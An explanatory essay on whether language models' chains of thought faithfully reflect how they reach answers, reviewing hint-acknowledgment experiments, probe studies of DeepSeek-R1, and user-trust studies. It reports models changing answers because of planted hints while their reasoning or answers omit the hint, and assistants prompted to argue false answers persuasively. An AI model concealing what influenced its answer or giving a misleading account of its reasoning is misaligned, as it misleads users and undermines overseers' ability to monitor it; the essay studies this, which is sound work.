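If a model says only that the painter Watts was 30 years older than Ellen Terry, the reader has nothing to examine. If it also gives their birth years as 1817 and 1847, the reader can check the subtraction and look up both dates. If the answer is wrong, the reader can find the step that caused the error. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people who think out loud often give some insight into their reasoning, so it is natural to hope for the same from a chain of thought.

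Many researchers assume that a model's visible reasoning is a ground for trust. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which disputes this, estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought also treated them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did.

When a reader can check every step, it doesn't matter how the model found the answer. But most readers can't check every step of a diagnosis or a tax opinion, so they rely partly on the impression that a sound process produced it. This reliance is reasonable only if the visible reasoning matches the actual process and readers can tell a sound process from an unsound one.

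### Whether the steps are the real ones

Turpin and colleagues tested this in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they added features to the prompt that favoured a particular answer, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct options or a suggestion from a supposed expert. The models' answers shifted towards the favoured answer, but their explanations did not mention the added features. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains that this result rules out a simple picture in which the question determines the chain of thought and the chain of thought alone determines the answer.

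Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) extended the test to models trained to reason. The researchers inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint had influenced the answer. Young reports that the chain of thought mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that a chain of thought discloses what influenced the answer.

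Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint only moved that option to the top of the list. With the other five, which added text to the question, the models switched to the wrong option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain of thought openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

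In another method, Young searched for telltale phrases and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The table shows how often each method found an acknowledgment.

| The hint | Claude as judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself supposedly chose this option earlier | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
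| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The large gap for the professor's opinion is probably because the phrase search accepts any mention of the professor, whereas Claude had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint. No single percentage therefore measures how faithful a model is. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude as judge, nearly twice Anthropic's figure. Young's suggested reasons are more explicit hints, a looser standard and possible updates to the model. Even at that rate, R1 left out the hint in about a quarter of the cases where the hint had changed its answer.

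People who read only the final answer learn much less. In a rough keyword count, the models referred to the hint in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young found that in 11.8% of the cases where a model followed a misleading hint, neither the chain of thought nor the answer acknowledged it.

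Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving something out is different from giving a false account, since a short text can't describe everything that happens in a large network. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. If the answer then changed, the model must have been using the text. The answer changed for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for 60% in one setting.

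They also generated many chains of thought for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 chains mentioned it reached about 90% for Gemma 3 4B. But a reader usually sees only one chain. If each chain had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of 16 mentioned it (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but a reader of a single chain would miss it 87% of the time. With hints in the question's metadata, generating more chains made little difference.

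The objection shows that a chain of thought can contribute to an answer without revealing everything that influenced the answer. This makes it more useful to researchers studying the model than to a patient who reads a plausible case for a treatment and doesn't learn that the model switched to it after seeing a professor's name.

### Reasoning that the model has to write down

A model can follow a professor's suggestion without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the suggestion. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave models mathematics problems they couldn't solve on their own, with clues to the answers. Some clues required a calculation or were buried in an exchange of emails. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only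 three in which it plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

This is a looser standard than Anthropic's. In one of METR's invented examples, a model passes because it writes out the steps of a calculation, even though it claims to have seen the calculation in a dream. METR also used a prompt that made models rely on the clues consistently, and it acknowledges that the prompt could have made them mention the clues more often. Still, the result is strong evidence that a model usually writes out its reasoning when it can't reach the answer without doing so.

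Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared a model's written reasoning with its internal activity. They trained a small program called a probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from that activity partway through its reasoning. Another model read the text up to the same point and judged whether it indicated an answer. On MMLU, whose exam questions mostly require recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, well before the text indicated one. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, the two methods improved together. The gap between their rates of improvement averaged 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA.

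For gpt-oss-120b, the gaps were 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its internal activity even on hard questions. However, some of the apparent deliberation was genuine, since the text changed direction almost only in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted substantially.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found a similar difference between tasks by removing single steps from the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's score for how often a step was necessary was 91–93% on school mathematics but 40% on judging whether film reviews were positive. These scores may be somewhat high, because a missing step might also confuse a model that didn't need it.

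These results are least encouraging for the factual questions where hallucinations are hardest to catch. A model can often recall a date or make one up without writing any steps, and the text that follows may not show which it did.

A chain of thought can nevertheless help predict what a model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a second model read the first model's explanation and predicted its answer to a related question, for example about another case in a set of heart disease records. The explanations contained information useful for these predictions for every model tested. But a model can be predictably wrong, so predicting its answers is not enough to justify relying on them.

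### Whether readers can judge the steps

Even a faithful chain of thought helps only readers who can recognize a bad step. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school and knew the basic science, but most could not solve the problems. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each one they judged correctly.

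Five groups of 25 people saw different explanations. One group saw a summary of the reasoning, which is what the leading companies usually show users. The last column gives the share of accepted answers that were right, calculated from the published rate of false trust.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53% |
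| Full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 58% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 56% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 59% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought persuade people without informing them, but their figures only partly support this. The full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, so it helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The one-sided argument raised acceptance of both, which fits the conclusion better.

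Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, and the main results have no significance tests, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. It is clearer that none of the explanations helped much. People in every group accepted about half of the wrong answers. Accepting every answer would have given them 50% right answers, and the best explanation raised that to only 59%.

The participants were also poor judges of which explanations revealed how the AI had worked. They rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding this 83% of the time and the chain of thought only 56.5%, even though a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written the argument after R1 answered. When participants found the chain of thought helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers, although only half of all the answers in the study were right.

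Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general knowledge questions. Reasoning models may further increase reliance on wrong answers. Wang and colleagues warn that these models' hallucinations look more structured and coherent, which makes them harder to detect.

Hearing an assistant's reasons in conversation may not help people judge whether to trust it either. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an assistant. In the first four discussions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. When people received no feedback, the assistant that had always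 been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that had always been right.

The test was hard. In a trial of the questions, students choosing between two options got only 47% right, so they had little knowledge to help them catch a bad argument. The researchers also told the assistants to defend false answers, and the resulting arguments may differ from those a model gives when it is mistaken. But people often consult an assistant about subjects on which they are just as easily misled.

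Showing people an AI's confidence has had mixed results. Palod and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Yunfeng Zhang and others, in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions. Even a well-calibrated label of "80%" doesn't show which two in ten answers are wrong. It helps only if people can handle less certain answers differently, such as by looking them up. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites two more recent laboratory studies in which signs of uncertainty reduced overreliance and highlighting based on confidence helped people catch errors.

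### Whether better models remain readable

METR's result depends on tasks that a model can't do without writing out its reasoning, and there may be fewer of these as models improve. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould and Woodruff) reports that the length of the tasks models can complete with no chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. Boppana and colleagues likewise found that the full-sized DeepSeek-R1 had often settled on its MMLU answers near the start of its reasoning, while a 1.5-billion-parameter version settled on them only in the second half.

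OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The decline is not uniform. In Young's experiment, size explained only about 7% of the variation in how often models acknowledged hints, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged them more often than the older R1. Two models with 32 billion parameters differed by almost 25 percentage points, so training can evidently make a large difference. But users can't assume that a newer model's reasoning is as informative as its predecessor's.

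### Track records, sources and independent checks

A measured track record gives people an error rate, which they can't get by reading a chain of thought. Suppose a company checks 300 randomly chosen answers of the kind it needs and finds no errors. If 1% of such answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the true rate is probably below 1%. The company can make this estimate without knowing how the model works or whether its chain of thought is faithful.

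People do respond to a track record if they can see it. When Jones and colleagues told participants the correct answer after each discussion, participants relied 67% of the time on the assistant that had always been right and 21% of the time on the one that had always been wrong. Their trust was high at first and fell when they saw mistakes. In ordinary use, someone who acts on a wrong date or a bad legal argument may not discover the error for months, so the company's deliberate check is often the only source of such feedback.

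A track record has limits too. It applies only to similar questions and to the version of the model that was tested, and it doesn't show which answers are wrong. An assistant with an excellent record on common drugs may still invent a dose for a rare one.

Cited sources provide evidence from outside the model about a particular answer. *PaperTrail* summarizes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. The benefit depends on whether the source supports the claim, and models often cite pages that don't. A link the reader never opens can make an answer seem more credible, but it provides little evidence that the answer is right.

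Independent checks, such as running code or verifying a formal proof, also test the particular answer, and they don't require the reader to follow the reasoning. They give the strongest grounds for trust, but many answers can't be checked this way.

Visible reasoning is most useful alongside these, because it breaks an answer into claims that people can check separately. If a model gives Watts's birth year as 1827 and concludes that he was only 20 years older than Terry, the reader still needs a biography to find the mistake, but knows which date to look up.
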